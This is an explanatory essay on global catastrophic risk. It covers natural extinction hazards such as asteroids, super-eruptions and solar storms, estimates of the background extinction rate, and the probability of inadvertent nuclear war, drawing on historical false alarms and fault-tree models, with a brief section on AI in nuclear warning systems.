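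An impact as large as Chicxulub would be harder to survive than any nuclear winter, because photosynthesis might stop everywhere and even islands could not rely on their crops. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) considers an impact of that size a threat to the species. But Salotti (2022) examined how people might live through one and concluded that a 10-kilometre asteroid would leave some survivors, and that killing everyone would take one about 100 kilometres across. The larger asteroid would have a thousand times the mass if made of the same rock.

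## How often does nature supply such an event?

As far as anyone knows, nothing as large as the Chicxulub asteroid has hit the Earth in the 66 million years since. Smaller impacts and large volcanic eruptions happen more often but leave more survivors, so the rate of a natural event means little without its size. Astronomers and geologists have estimated the rates of the known hazards one by one. The length of time that humans have survived sets an upper limit on the rate of extinction from all natural hazards together, including any that nobody has thought of.

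### Asteroids

Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them closer to the Sun than 1.3 times the Earth's distance from it. Most surveys measure only how bright an object looks, and a large dark asteroid can look as bright as a small pale one. To estimate size, Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (*NEOMOD 3*, 2024) combined survey data on more than 15,000 of these objects with infrared measurements of how much light 428 of them reflect. They estimated that 830 near-Earth objects, give or take 60, are more than 1 km wide. Earlier estimates were mostly between 960 and 1,000.

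*NEOMOD* (2023), the first version of the model, gives each object an average chance of hitting the Earth of about 1.5 in 1,000 per million years. For 830 objects, that makes one impact every 800,000 years. NASA's figure is one every 500,000 years, according to Sky at Night Magazine's *These are NASA's top 5 biggest asteroid threats*. At NASA's rate, the chance of an impact in a given century is 1 in 5,000.

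A large asteroid is less likely to hit the Earth this century than in an average century. By February 2023, astronomers had found about 95% of the estimated 962 kilometre-sized near-Earth asteroids, according to *The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years* (Fuentes-Muñoz, Scheeres and colleagues, 2023). For each asteroid, astronomers work out the range of orbits that fit the observations, follow that range forward and check whether any part of it meets the Earth. An impact requires the two orbits to come close enough together and both bodies to reach that place at the same time. About 40 of the known asteroids of this size have orbits that pass within 1.5 million kilometres of the Earth's orbit, but none of them threatens to hit the Earth in the next 100 years.

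Only the undiscovered asteroids can therefore still hit this century. If they are as dangerous on average as the others, then

chance this century ≈ 1/5,000 × 5% = 1/100,000

Ord's published figure is about 1 in 120,000, which would mean that 4.2% of the asteroids are undiscovered. Counting asteroids gives a similar result, since 5% of 962 is 48, and at the NEOMOD rate the combined chance that one of those 48 hits Earth is about 1 in 140,000 per century. Ord's figure is therefore about right if 95% of the asteroids have been discovered.

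It may even be too high. Sky at Night Magazine reported that NASA had counted 863 known asteroids over 1 km wide, more than the 830 that Nesvorný and colleagues think exist. Many of the sizes are guesses from brightness, so some of the 863 are probably smaller. Newberry (2021) points out in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* that if the best population models are accurate, astronomers have already found every asteroid of this size. The remaining risk is then mainly the chance that the models are wrong.

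Ord's estimate of 1 in 120,000 covers asteroids between 1 and 10 km wide. Newberry reports that Ord puts the chance for larger ones at about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century and 1 in 150 million in this one. This century's figure is lower because astronomers have very probably found them all. Comets may add another 1 in 120,000 or so. They are harder to find because they spend most of their time far from the Sun.

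A 1 km asteroid might not cause a global catastrophe. A 1992 NASA report estimated that an asteroid between 1 and 10 km wide could kill a quarter of the world's population. But *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites researchers who think the smallest of these would not cause a global catastrophe. On that view, impacts that seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen only about once every 15 million years.

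The all-clear is also only temporary, because astronomers cannot predict where on its orbit an asteroid will be more than a few centuries from now. Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues found that almost 150 of the known large asteroids will have orbits within 1.5 million kilometres of the Earth's at some time in the next thousand years. Later generations will have to keep repeating the calculation.

### Eruptions as large as Toba

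Toba, on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, erupted about 74,000 years ago. It threw out roughly 10 trillion tonnes of material and was the most severe eruption of the past two million years. Published estimates of how often eruptions that large happen range from once every 60,000 years to once every 6 million years.

Much of that range comes from having so few examples. Suppose geologists had a complete record of the past 100,000 years, with exactly one eruption of Toba's size. If such eruptions happened every 18,000 years on average, a 100,000-year period would contain one or none only 2.5% of the time. If they happened every 4 million years on average, it would contain at least one only 2.5% of the time. A single eruption is therefore compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with any average interval between 18,000 and 4 million years.

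Looking further back would provide more examples, but the older record is less complete. Rain and rivers wear old deposits away, newer deposits bury them, and many lie on the sea floor. Geologists must estimate how many eruptions are missing, and different estimates lead to very different eruption rates. For super-eruptions, which throw out at least a trillion tonnes of material, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list a 2004 estimate of one every 1.1 million years and a 2018 estimate of one every 17,000 years.

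The newer figure comes from Rougier and colleagues. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, notes that their data include four super-eruptions in the past 100,000 years: Toba and one each in New Zealand, Japan and Guatemala. That is one every 25,000 years before any allowance for missing eruptions, so an interval of 17,000 years is believable and one of 1.1 million years is not. But the other three eruptions were at or only slightly above the threshold, while Toba was ten times above it, so the super-eruption rate mostly reflects eruptions much smaller than Toba.

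Eruptions one class smaller, like Tambora's in 1815, are even more frequent. *Four Global Catastrophic Risks* puts the average interval between them at a few hundred years at most.

### Did Toba nearly end the species?

Ambrose (1998) proposed that the Toba eruption caused a bottleneck, a sharp fall in the number of humans, and some researchers concluded that the species had nearly died out. A 2009 climate simulation made this more plausible because it produced global cooling of 8 to 17 °C.

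Most later evidence suggests otherwise. Archaeologists found signs that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and that hominins (humans and their close extinct relatives) survived it in India. Sediment from Lake Malawi shows no severe volcanic winter in East Africa. In a 2021 simulation, the parts of Africa where people lived cooled by less than 4 °C.

Each lake sediment measurement averages over decades, so it could miss a few terrible years followed by a quick recovery. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find the evidence from other great apes more conclusive. A global famine that nearly wiped out humans should have hit them too, but most show no bottleneck around that time. The possible exceptions are eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans, and the orangutans lived on the same island as the volcano. So Toba was probably disastrous for some populations but survivable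 for the species, at a time when there were far fewer people than now.

### Flood basalts and exploding stars

The largest volcanic events on Earth are flood basalts, outpourings of lava that can continue for hundreds of thousands of years. They happen every 20 to 30 million years, and geologists have linked several to mass extinctions. Another might threaten humans too, but it would probably unfold too slowly to kill everyone within a century.

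A nearby supernova (an exploding star) or a gamma-ray burst (a brief, intense beam of radiation from space) could destroy much of the ozone layer. Both are extremely rare. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give an interval of 170 million years for gamma-ray bursts, while Baum says supernovae and gamma-ray bursts together threaten the Earth about once every 330 million years. Both cite the same 2004 paper, so the difference between their figures gives some idea of how rough they are.

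| Event | Average interval | Chance in an average century |
|---|---|---|
| Super-eruption (at least 1 trillion tonnes) | 17,000 years | 1 in 170 |
| Eruption of Toba's size | 60,000 to 6 million years | 1 in 600 to 1 in 60,000 |
| Asteroid over 1 km | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Flood basalt | 20 to 30 million years | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 300,000 |
| Nearby supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |
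| Asteroid over 10 km | 150 million years | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million |

### The limit that survival sets

A list like this leaves out any hazard that nobody has discovered. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from the fact that humans are still here. If natural causes have the same small probability, m, of ending the species each year (the background extinction rate), the chance of surviving for T years is about e^(−mT).

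If m were large, surviving this long would have been extraordinarily lucky. To find a limit, rule out any rate that would have given humans less than a 10% chance of lasting until now:

e^(−mT) ≥ 0.1, so m ≤ ln(10) ÷ T ≈ 2.3 ÷ T

The genus *Homo*, which includes modern humans and extinct relatives such as *Homo erectus*, is about 2 million years old. With T = 2,000,000, m is below about 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. A shorter record gives a weaker limit, and so does a stricter standard for what counts as too lucky:

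| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly limit if survival had at least a 10% chance | Yearly limit if survival had at least a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossil from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

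Every figure in the table is an upper limit, not an estimate. The calculation would give the same limits if the true rate were zero, because humans would still have survived. Together, the 10 km asteroids, flood basalts, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts occur about once every 16 million years, which is a chance of about 1 in 160,000 per century. Even if every one of these events killed everyone, which is unlikely, their combined rate would be only about a twentieth of the strictest limit.

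The same reasoning limits how deadly a super-eruption can be. At a rate of one every 17,000 years, nearly 120 have occurred since *Homo* appeared. For our ancestors to have had at least a 10% chance of surviving them all, the average chance of extinction per eruption must have been no more than about 2%.

Using the whole genus is questionable because several of its species died out. Someone who cares only about *Homo sapiens* should use the 200,000-year record, which gives a ceiling of about 1 in 870 a century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their results against other species. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. If the risk is constant, those lifespans imply an extinction rate between 1 in 900,000 and 1 in 1.4 million a year, just below the strictest ceiling. The highest estimate for mammals, 1.8 extinctions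 per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year, is above that ceiling, though other estimates are much lower.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the danger to people today. Many species die out slowly through competition or a changing habitat, and modern humans probably drove some of the other hominins to extinction. None of those species lived on every continent or could store food for years.

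### Could survivors be misled by their own survival?

If a natural disaster had ended the species, nobody would be around to calculate its extinction rate, so anyone who does the calculation will find an unbroken record of survival, however dangerous the world has been. Humans may simply have been lucky. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect, and if it is strong enough, the upper bound on the extinction rate estimated from that record is too low.

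Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for it by adding a second event to their model, the moment when a species becomes able to study its own past. They then calculated the chance of a record at least as long as ours using only the histories in which that moment came before extinction. They tried four versions of the model. In the first, the ability is equally likely to appear in any year. In the second, the chance rises over time. In the third, several steps have to happen in order, and in the fourth, the ability always takes a fixed number of years to appear.

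With a constant chance, the ceiling from the 200,000-year record rises from 1 in 87,000 a year to about 1 in 53,000 at most, however slowly observers normally develop. An example shows why. If species typically died out after 1,000 years but took a million years on average to produce a scientist, very few would ever produce one, and those that did would happen to do it early. Their scientists would look back on a record of about 1,000 years. A scientist with a 200,000-year record can therefore conclude that she probably doesn't live in such a world.

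This argument fails in the fixed-time version. If science always takes 200,000 years to develop, every scientist finds a record at least that long, so its length gives no information about the risk. Nearly the same is true of the versions with rising chances or several steps when early success is almost impossible.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed time implausible, because biological and cultural change nearly always involves some chance. As evidence that the timing was not fixed, they cite artwork and advanced tools in Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

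This is good evidence about art and tools, but weaker evidence about science. Farming and writing appeared only in the past 10,000 years or so, and Baum notes that the warm, favourable climate of that period may have been crucial for civilisation. *Homo sapiens* had lived through only one earlier warm period, from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago. If civilisation needs a warm period, the ice ages partly determined when it could begin, although people could in principle have developed it during the earlier one. This problem is probably worse for the 2-million-year record, because large brains took much of that time to evolve. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ran their models only on the 200,000-year record.

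The best reply to the objection is evidence that doesn't depend on human survival. Craters, volcanic deposits and the fossils of other mammals would look much the same whether or not our ancestors had survived. If Toba-like disasters regularly came close to killing everyone, more of the other great apes should show the damage.

### Does a record set by foragers still apply?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling holds only if natural risks are no greater now than they were for our ancestors. Baum thinks this assumption fails. For nearly all of the past 200,000 years, people lived in small, scattered groups that found their own food. Modern people depend on things foragers never had, such as electricity, fertiliser and long-distance trade, so an event that foragers barely noticed could now do enormous damage. For instance, a strong solar storm had almost no effect on people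 before electrical networks existed.

Baum is clearly right about the collapse of civilisation. A society that has existed for only a few centuries can't have a 2-million-year record of surviving collapse. Applying the same formula to an industrial civilisation about 200 years old gives a ceiling of roughly 1 in 87 a year, which rules out very little. Our ancestors may have lived through many impacts and eruptions that would cause a collapse today. The record of human survival therefore shows almost nothing about how often nature could cause a global catastrophe, and researchers have to study each hazard and each thing society depends on separately.

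The objection is much weaker for extinction. Modern dependencies make people easier to starve in large numbers, but more than eight billion people now live across almost every environment on land, with stored food and scientific knowledge. Baum imagines a future in which nobody is a subsistence farmer and only subsistence farming could keep anyone alive after a collapse. That could end the species, but it does not describe the world today. Survivors of a collapse would face many of the natural dangers that foragers lived with for most of human history, but they would lack the foragers' skills and might have to learn them in a damaged environment.

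Disease is the most serious exception. Fan and colleagues (2016), whom Baum cites, estimated a 1.6% chance each year of a pandemic that kills at least 0.1% of the world's population. In prehistory, a much deadlier disease might have killed one isolated group without spreading further, leaving no archaeological trace. Aircraft and large cities could now spread the same disease around the world. Baum concludes that even a high yearly probability of extinction from natural pandemics would be consistent with the historical evidence.

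The risk of human extinction from natural disease could be high today even though it was low in the past, but the increase would have to be very large. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for the annual risk to exceed 1 in 1,000, modern conditions must have multiplied it by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the strictest upper limit on the past risk is right. They would then count most of the risk as human-made, while Baum would drop the distinction between natural and human-made risks. Under either classification, such a pandemic could happen without an adversary.

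## How easily could a nuclear war start by mistake?

Unlike an asteroid impact or a natural pandemic, a nuclear war requires human preparation, and governments have kept themselves prepared for one since the 1950s. A war could start by mistake because the United States and Russia can fire many of their missiles within minutes of a warning. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) calls a nuclear war inadvertent when a government wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires what it believes is a counter-attack. The paper distinguishes this from an accidental or unauthorised launch, in which a weapon fires without an order from the country's leaders, and from a deliberate first strike by a government that understands the situation.

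### From sensor to launch

Satellites detect the hot exhaust of a missile launch, and radars on the ground track missiles in flight. In the American procedure that Barrett and colleagues describe, a report from one kind of sensor leads to a Missile Display Conference, where officers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, check the data. If a second kind of sensor confirms the report, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If NORAD then has high confidence that the attack is real, the president joins a Missile Attack Conference and decides whether to fire. Barrett and colleagues assume that Russia's procedure is roughly the same.

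Almost all false alarms end at the first stage. Each year from 1977 to 1983, NORAD held between 43 and 255 display conferences and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. As far as anyone knows, the United States has never held a Missile Attack Conference.

Real conferences are less orderly than the diagram. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre connected Colonel William Odom, a White House military assistant, to a threat assessment call. Odom (1979) reported in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three West Coast radars had indicated, with high confidence, that a submarine-launched missile would land in the sea off Oregon. He wrote that the duty officer should technically have added the defence secretary and the national security adviser to the call. The officers considered doing so but did not. It was a false alarm. The National Security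 Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom had wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left.

The time to decide is so short because each side fears that a first strike would destroy its missiles in their silos and cut its leaders off from their forces. A government could wait for the explosions and retaliate with its submarines, but if it wants to use its silo missiles too, it must decide before the first warheads arrive. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and detecting it, assessing the warning and sending out the order take up much of that time.

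People often call any launch of this kind "launch on warning". Barrett and colleagues reserve that term for a launch based on one kind of sensor, and use "launch under attack" when both satellites and radars must agree. Waiting for both screens out more false alarms, but it leaves less time to decide. Their best guesses, which they took from a 1986 study, are:

| Apparent attack | Country warned | Minutes to decide, one kind of sensor | Minutes to decide, two kinds |
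|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | United States | 20 | 15 |
| Land-based missiles | Russia | 16 | 11 |
| Submarine missiles | United States | 3 | 0 |
| Submarine missiles | Russia | 0 | 0 |

In a crisis, it takes less evidence to make a false alarm convincing. According to Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two of them were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. In a tense period, intelligence would already point to an attack, so a single faulty sensor could be enough to produce that confidence. NORAD also worried about sabotage, and in a crisis it would have treated an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

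### The NORAD alarm of 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, although the president was not aboard.

Reporters heard that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists still gives that explanation. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that account a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The alarm ended after about six minutes because the satellites showed no missiles.

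The evidence for how close the November alarm came to starting a war includes a story told by Robert Gates, later the defence secretary. In his version, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at three in the morning reporting that 250 missiles were on their way, then a second call raising the number to 2,200. He was a minute away from telephoning President Carter when a third caller reported that other warning systems showed nothing. But Gates had the story second-hand, and the political scientist Scott Sagan puts the November alarm at 8:50 in the morning, Colorado time. Brzezinski's calls may instead have come during a night-time alarm in June 1980.

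Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, rejects the claim that such warnings nearly led to war. He is right that the formal procedure never reached its last stage, the Missile Attack Conference. But if Gates's story is even roughly true, the president came within a minute of being told of 2,200 incoming missiles without that stage being reached.

### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite watching the American missile fields detected sunlight reflected off high clouds in its line of sight, and the computer reported one missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the satellite system, which was still new. Ground radars then detected no missiles.

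Petrov became famous as the man who saved the world. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that a war would have started if Petrov had reported differently, because Soviet commanders would have waited for radar to confirm an attack. Barrett and colleagues also rate the incident as equivalent to a threat assessment that went no further.

The political background made the false alarm more dangerous, though historians disagree about how much. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and in November Soviet forces reacted to a NATO exercise, Able Archer, by readying some nuclear bombers. But War on the Rocks (2021) quotes Jack Matlock, the White House's senior Soviet expert, who thought that Soviet leaders were not very nervous about an imminent clash. If he was right, they would have been less inclined to believe the warning.

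### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. Their radar worked properly, but the rocket looked to them like a missile from an American submarine. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated the briefcase he could use to authorise a nuclear launch. After a few minutes, the crews could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

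Barrett and colleagues know of no other case in which a warning led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) write in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* that Russia nearly launched, but they also point out that experts disagree sharply about near misses in general. Lewis and colleagues (2014) think that several incidents came quite close to nuclear war, while Tertrais (2017) thinks that none has since 1945. The sceptics have a good case here. Relations with the West were friendly and one rocket was a poor reason to start a war, so the alarm could have reached the president without bringing him close to ordering a launch.

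### A fault tree for mistaken launch

Barrett and colleagues tried to turn such incidents into a yearly probability. They used a fault tree, a method from engineering that starts with a disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Where several things must all go wrong, their probabilities multiply. Where any one of several routes is enough, the rates of the routes add. In simplified form, one route looks like this:

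launches per year = false alarms per year × P(second stage) × P(reaches leaders) × P(leaders fire)

Each P is the probability of that step, given the steps before it. The main inputs are:

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage false alarms in each country | 43 to 255 a year | US data, 1977–1983 |
| Second-stage false alarms in each country | 0 or 2 a year | US data, 1977–1983 |
| Average time to resolve a first-stage alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
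| Chance that a US-Russian crisis begins | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Mainly the Cuban missile crisis |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that leaders fire at a top-level false alarm in calm times | Averages 1 in 3 | The 1995 rocket |
| The same chance in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100% | No known cases |

In calm times, only a second-stage alarm can reach the leaders. In a crisis, a first-stage alarm can do so too if nobody resolves it in time. If alarms take y minutes to resolve on average and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is

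P(unresolved) = e^(−w/y)

If officers have 16 minutes to resolve a false alarm and take 3.5 minutes on average, the chance that they don't finish in time is about 1%. If the attack seems to come from a nearby submarine and they have no time, the chance is 100%. At a typical rate of 149 first-stage alarms a year, each country would have eight or nine in a three-week crisis, so even the routine faults that officers clear up every few days would become dangerous.

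Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from these ranges. They did this under two assumptions about the leaders:

| Assumption | Mean yearly probability | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might fire at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would fire only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The range matters more than the median. The chance of at least one inadvertent war in a century is about 60% at 0.9% a year, but 2% at 0.02% a year. The top of the range, 7% a year, is now less believable, because at that rate the chance of getting from 1975, when the modelled procedures began, to 2026 without such a war is only about 2.5%. At 0.9% a year it is 63%, so the fact that no such war has happened gives little reason to prefer one of the lower figures over another.

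The probability that leaders would fire is the weakest input. The 1 in 3 for calm times is almost no evidence about how presidents would behave, because it comes from applying a standard formula to the only known case, in which the leaders did not fire. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that some of their other inputs are probably too high as well. On the other hand, the model leaves out many ways things could go wrong, and its alarm data are more than forty years old because NORAD stopped publishing them. Hellman wants much more work of this kind, but warns in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that methods from nuclear power and spaceflight are hard to transfer to deterrence.

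A terrorist nuclear explosion could also look like the start of an attack by the other country, but in the model's base case ordinary false alarms reach the leaders about 17 times as often. This result assumes that terrorists do not time their attacks. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that a group that deliberately struck during a crisis would be more dangerous than the model estimates.

By the same calculations, the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts and each believed that the other had done so. Keeping both forces off alert half of the time would roughly halve the median.

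### Fourteen ways to start a war

False alarms are only part of the risk of nuclear war. Baum and colleagues divide that risk into 14 scenarios. In six, a government knowingly launches the first nuclear strike after a crisis, a proxy war or a direct war escalates, intentionally or not. In four, a nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist attack, leads a government to retaliate against the wrong state. The last four are false alarms, caused by military exercises, harmless events like the Norwegian rocket, human error or faulty technology.

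They also list 60 historical incidents but give no probability, because it would require too much guesswork. That is a reasonable choice, since a statistician would first have to decide which incidents count as near misses, and accounts of them can conflict. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, American ships harassed the Soviet submarine B-59 with practice depth charges. In some accounts, one officer, Vasili Arkhipov, vetoed the launch of a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's communications officer recalled that Arkhipov calmed the captain down, but that the crew never came close to firing deliberately.

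Hellman had earlier put the risk of nuclear war from all causes at about 1% a year, nearly the same as the Barrett median for mistaken launches alone. Both figures can be right only if mistakes account for almost all of the risk, but it is more likely that at least one is wrong.

### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. These technologies are complex, so small faults combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one step follows another too fast for anyone to work out what is happening. Nuclear forces that must fire within minutes have both properties.

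Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to prove him wrong. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and leave little room for error, yet they rarely have disasters. The Berkeley group credited backup systems, constant training, leaders who put safety first and a culture in which junior staff can halt an operation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend learning from such organisations to prevent catastrophic accidents, but add that giving up an accident-prone technology may sometimes be better.

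In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear command. He found a long series of near misses. The reliability school would have expected few, because the armed forces had money, discipline and the strongest possible reason to avoid a mistake. Safety measures had helped to cause some of the near misses. In 1968, for example, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland while on a flight to check that the radar was still intact. If one of its bombs had exploded, the United States could have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack on the radar.

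During the Cuban missile crisis, a bear intruding on a base in Minnesota set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and nuclear-armed aircraft headed for the runway.

NORAD's later record only slightly supports the reliability school. In June 1980, a 46-cent computer chip put the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Unlike in 1979, NORAD did not send up fighters, so it had learned something. But Sagan complains that officials blamed the chip and avoided asking why the system had been designed so badly. In its 1981 report *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, the GAO, which audits for Congress, blamed poor management and inadequate computers. By 1985, the GAO found that NORAD had addressed the known faults but false warnings continued.

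Sagan's evidence convincingly shows that good organisation does not eliminate false alarms. It is less decisive about launches, because some check has stopped every alarm so far. Those checks give strong combined protection only if they fail independently, and a crisis weakens several of them at once. The two countries can also alarm each other. After the 1980 incident, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American bombers starting their engines and raise their own alert, setting off a chain reaction. A Pentagon official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as America's.

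### The situation in 2026

About 12,000 nuclear warheads exist, and the United States and Russia own nearly 90% of them. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range forces, expired in February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, but inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty did not regulate alert levels, so its end did not by itself make a false alarm more likely. But neither side now has a legal limit on how many warheads it deploys, and each has to guess more about the other's forces. That increases the fear of a first strike, which is why both keep missiles ready to launch.

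The war in Ukraine probably matters more. In 2013, Barrett and colleagues thought their estimate for the chance of a crisis was probably too high, because it was based mostly on the Cold War and relations had improved since. That reason for lowering it is much weaker now. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir. Barrett and colleagues cite a description of Russian doctrine in which an attack on key parts of the warning system can count as a first strike.

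Governments are also deciding how far to let artificial intelligence into these systems. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. Their agreement is narrower than the American policy because it doesn't cover who or what prepares the information for that decision. Humans were also in control during the false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, so keeping them in control preserves an existing safeguard without adding a new one.

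In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) consider the combination of AI and nuclear weapons far more likely to cause a global catastrophe than autonomous weapons such as drones. They note that AI systems are prone to manipulation and unexpected failures, and that many armed forces buy them without clear safety standards. They also expect technical and organisational obstacles to slow adoption.

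AI could still prevent some mistakes. Suppose it halved the average time needed to resolve an alarm, from 3.5 minutes to 1.75. With 16 minutes to decide, the chance that an alarm would remain unresolved would fall from 1% to about 0.01%. With 3 minutes it would fall from 42% to 18%, and with no time at all it would not change. The benefit is smallest for submarine missiles, which already give the least warning.

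There are stronger reasons to worry about rare events. Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train a warning system largely on simulations, and the false attack of 1979 was a simulation. Petrov was suspicious partly because his satellites were new and unreliable. An officer whose system had been right a thousand times would find it harder to dismiss the next warning. AI that analyses intelligence could also convince leaders that an attack is coming. In Blair's account of NORAD, that would be half of the evidence they need.

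Automation can give leaders a reason to wait. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, through which a few officers in a bunker could order retaliation if the leadership had been destroyed. A leader who trusts such a system has less need to fire early, but the system also leaves the final decision to fewer people. AI will probably reduce the number of routine false alarms and make the remaining ones more persuasive. Whether this makes a mistaken launch less likely depends mostly on whether leaders use any time they gain to wait for better evidence. An AI that set out to use nuclear weapons would be an adversary, which is a different danger from an accident.

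### What one mistake can do

The Barrett model estimates probabilities only up to the decision to fire. As Baum and colleagues note, a mistaken launch might involve only a few weapons, though a government that believes it is under full attack has little reason to hold back. The other side could then respond to what would be a real attack, so sunlight reflected from a cloud could be enough to start a war in which the two arsenals could do most of their damage within hours.

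The explosions would not reach everyone, so a mistaken launch could lead to extinction mainly through a nuclear winter that no group of survivors outlasted. Smoke from burning cities would block the same amount of sunlight whether the war began with a faulty chip or a deliberate order.

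## Which other single points of failure could a simple event strike?

Sunlight is the largest dependency that everyone shares. People have created others, mostly in the past century, by linking systems that used to be separate and doing without spares. A solar storm, a modest volcanic eruption or an error in a computer file could strike one of these without an adversary.

### How dependence concentrates

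Concentration usually saves money. One big factory is cheaper to run than ten small ones, ships take the shortest route, and a company with the same software on every computer needs fewer technicians. Each choice is sensible, but together they leave fewer alternatives when something breaks.

*Globally Critical Infrastructure* (Kallenborn and Willis, 2025) defines its subject as systems whose loss would debilitate numerous countries in several regions. In 2020, for example, Pfizer chose two plants, in Belgium and Michigan, to mass-produce its Covid-19 vaccine, which it has shipped to 166 countries. Power grids, mobile networks and financial markets take their time signals from satellites. A country can depend heavily on such systems but have no legal power over how their owners protect them.

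When some parts of a system fail, they stop whatever passes through them, and the damage grows the longer the failure lasts. A container ship blocked the Suez Canal for six days in March 2021, but ships could still sail round Africa, and the canal worked again once the ship was free. Other parts pass their failure on to the parts around them. If a power line fails, its current shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload and switch off too, and the blackout can reach places where nothing was wrong. A small fault can then do as much damage as a large one. The electricity grid has both weaknesses, because a failure can spread through it and then stop everything that needs power.

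### Solar storms

The Sun sometimes throws out a huge cloud of magnetised gas. If the cloud hits the Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field, and the changing field drives electric currents through the ground and into long power lines. These currents vary slowly, while transformers are built for current that completes 50 or 60 cycles a second. A transformer that receives them can overheat. It also distorts the grid's current and lowers its voltage, which may cause protective equipment to switch off.

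In March 1989, a solar storm blacked out Quebec in about a minute and a half. Six million people lost power for around nine hours. The Carrington storm of September 1859 was probably much stronger, but there were no power grids then, and it mainly damaged telegraph systems.

Estimates of how often a storm like the Carrington Event occurs differ by a factor of more than twenty. In 2012, the physicist Pete Riley put the chance at 12% per decade. He and Jeffrey Love revised the estimate in 2017 and got two answers, depending on which curve they fitted to the record of smaller storms. In 2019, David Moriña and colleagues found a much lower chance.

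| Estimate | Chance in a decade | Chance in a century at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Riley | 12% | 72% |
| Riley and Love, power law | 10% | 65% |
| Riley and Love, log-normal curve | 3% | 26% |
| Moriña and colleagues | 0.5% to 1.9% | 5% to 17% |

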